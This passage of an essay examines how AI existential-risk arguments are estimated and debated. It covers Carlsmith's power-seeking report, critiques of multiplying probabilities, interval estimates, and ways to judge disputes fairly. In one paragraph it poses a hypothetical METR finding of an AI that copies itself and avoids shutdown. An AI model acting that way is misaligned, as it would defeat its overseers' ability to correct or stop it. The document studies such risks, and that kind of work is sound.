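Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* calls the report clear, extensive and well-reasoned. But Soares divided the argument into three steps and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of about 77%. He also distrusted estimates that multiply many probabilities together, as Yudkowsky had for some years. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about an even chance at each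 and arrived at 2%, but Trump won the nomination the next year.

Yudkowsky thinks such chains mislead because people don't properly imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. A candidate who has survived three of them is probably stronger than anyone had thought, so his chance at the fourth should be well above a half. The same can happen with premises. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities: either AI is the kind of technology for which each of six premises has a 90% chance, or it is the kind for which each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 1.6%. The right answer is

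0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27,

or 27%. Once the first premise has turned out true, the chance of the second is already 82%.

Chains also leave out other routes to the same result, and the answer depends on whether the chain leads to disaster or to survival. A sceptic in the adversarial collaboration can say that many things must go wrong before everyone dies. One of the worried participants answered that "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things must go right before everyone lives. If six things must go wrong and each has a 70% chance, the risk of disaster is 12%, but it is 88% if six things must go right with the same chance each. Both lists can look reasonable, so anyone who uses this method should write out both and work out why the answers differ.

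Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to estimate the steps more carefully, not to refuse to estimate them. Carlsmith had already asked for the probability of each claim given the ones before it. Soares also multiplied probabilities to get his 77%, and a doubtful assumption can go unnoticed inside one step of a short chain.

A single probability may also imply more knowledge than anyone has. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, gives the example of a six-sided die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Similarly, a person who can say only that each of six premises has a probability between 0.5 and 0.9 should put the probability of the conclusion between 0.016 and 0.53. That range is too wide to settle much, but it shows that the answer depends heavily on things nobody has measured.

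### How to judge a dispute fairly

The two sides could begin by agreeing on a text that states the argument. Goertzel had to write out MIRI's argument himself before he could criticise it, and Collier preferred Yudkowsky's old blog posts to his book. Carlsmith's report has worked better because its claims are separate and numbered, so MIRI's president and a panel of superforecasters could each say which they doubted. The text should also specify whether it is about goals that programmers write down or goals that a network learns.

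Each side would then restate the other's argument until the other side accepted the result. If Yudkowsky had first had to summarize Barnett's 2023 post to Barnett's satisfaction, he would probably have noticed that he was answering a charge Barnett hadn't made. The adversarial collaboration suggests that people can learn to do this in a few weeks.

Next they would name their cruxes and attach dates and probabilities to them. Without such a list, anyone comparing MIRI's record with that of the founders of Mechanize has to rely on whatever each happened to publish. Probabilities also let readers work out how much a result should change their minds, as with the question about an AI that copies itself and avoids a shutdown. If METR finds such an AI by 2030, the result will favour the worried group by 25 to 1, and a reader who began with no preference between the two groups as forecasters should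 then be about 96% confident in the worried one. If METR doesn't, the result will favour the sceptics by only 99 to 75, and the same reader should be about 57% confident in them. A prediction can test one side more severely than the other, and both should know this before they agree to it.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Both groups predicted too late a date, but the experts were closer, which is a reason to trust them somewhat more about how fast AI improves. The result provides hardly any evidence about what goals a very capable AI would have.

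Finally, somebody has to judge. Pinker was right to refuse Alexander an audience vote, since an hour with Soares was enough to move most of the newcomers at Harvard. Superforecasters would be better judges, because few of them have careers that depend on the answer. Carlsmith published their estimates for each of his claims in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, but Open Philanthropy, his employer, had agreed to pay $231,000 for the review. It would be better if both sides chose the judges and split a fee that didn't depend on the verdict. Such judges could decide whether a restatement is fair, whether a reply meets the objection, and whether a prediction came true, though they couldn't determine whether superintelligence will kill everyone.
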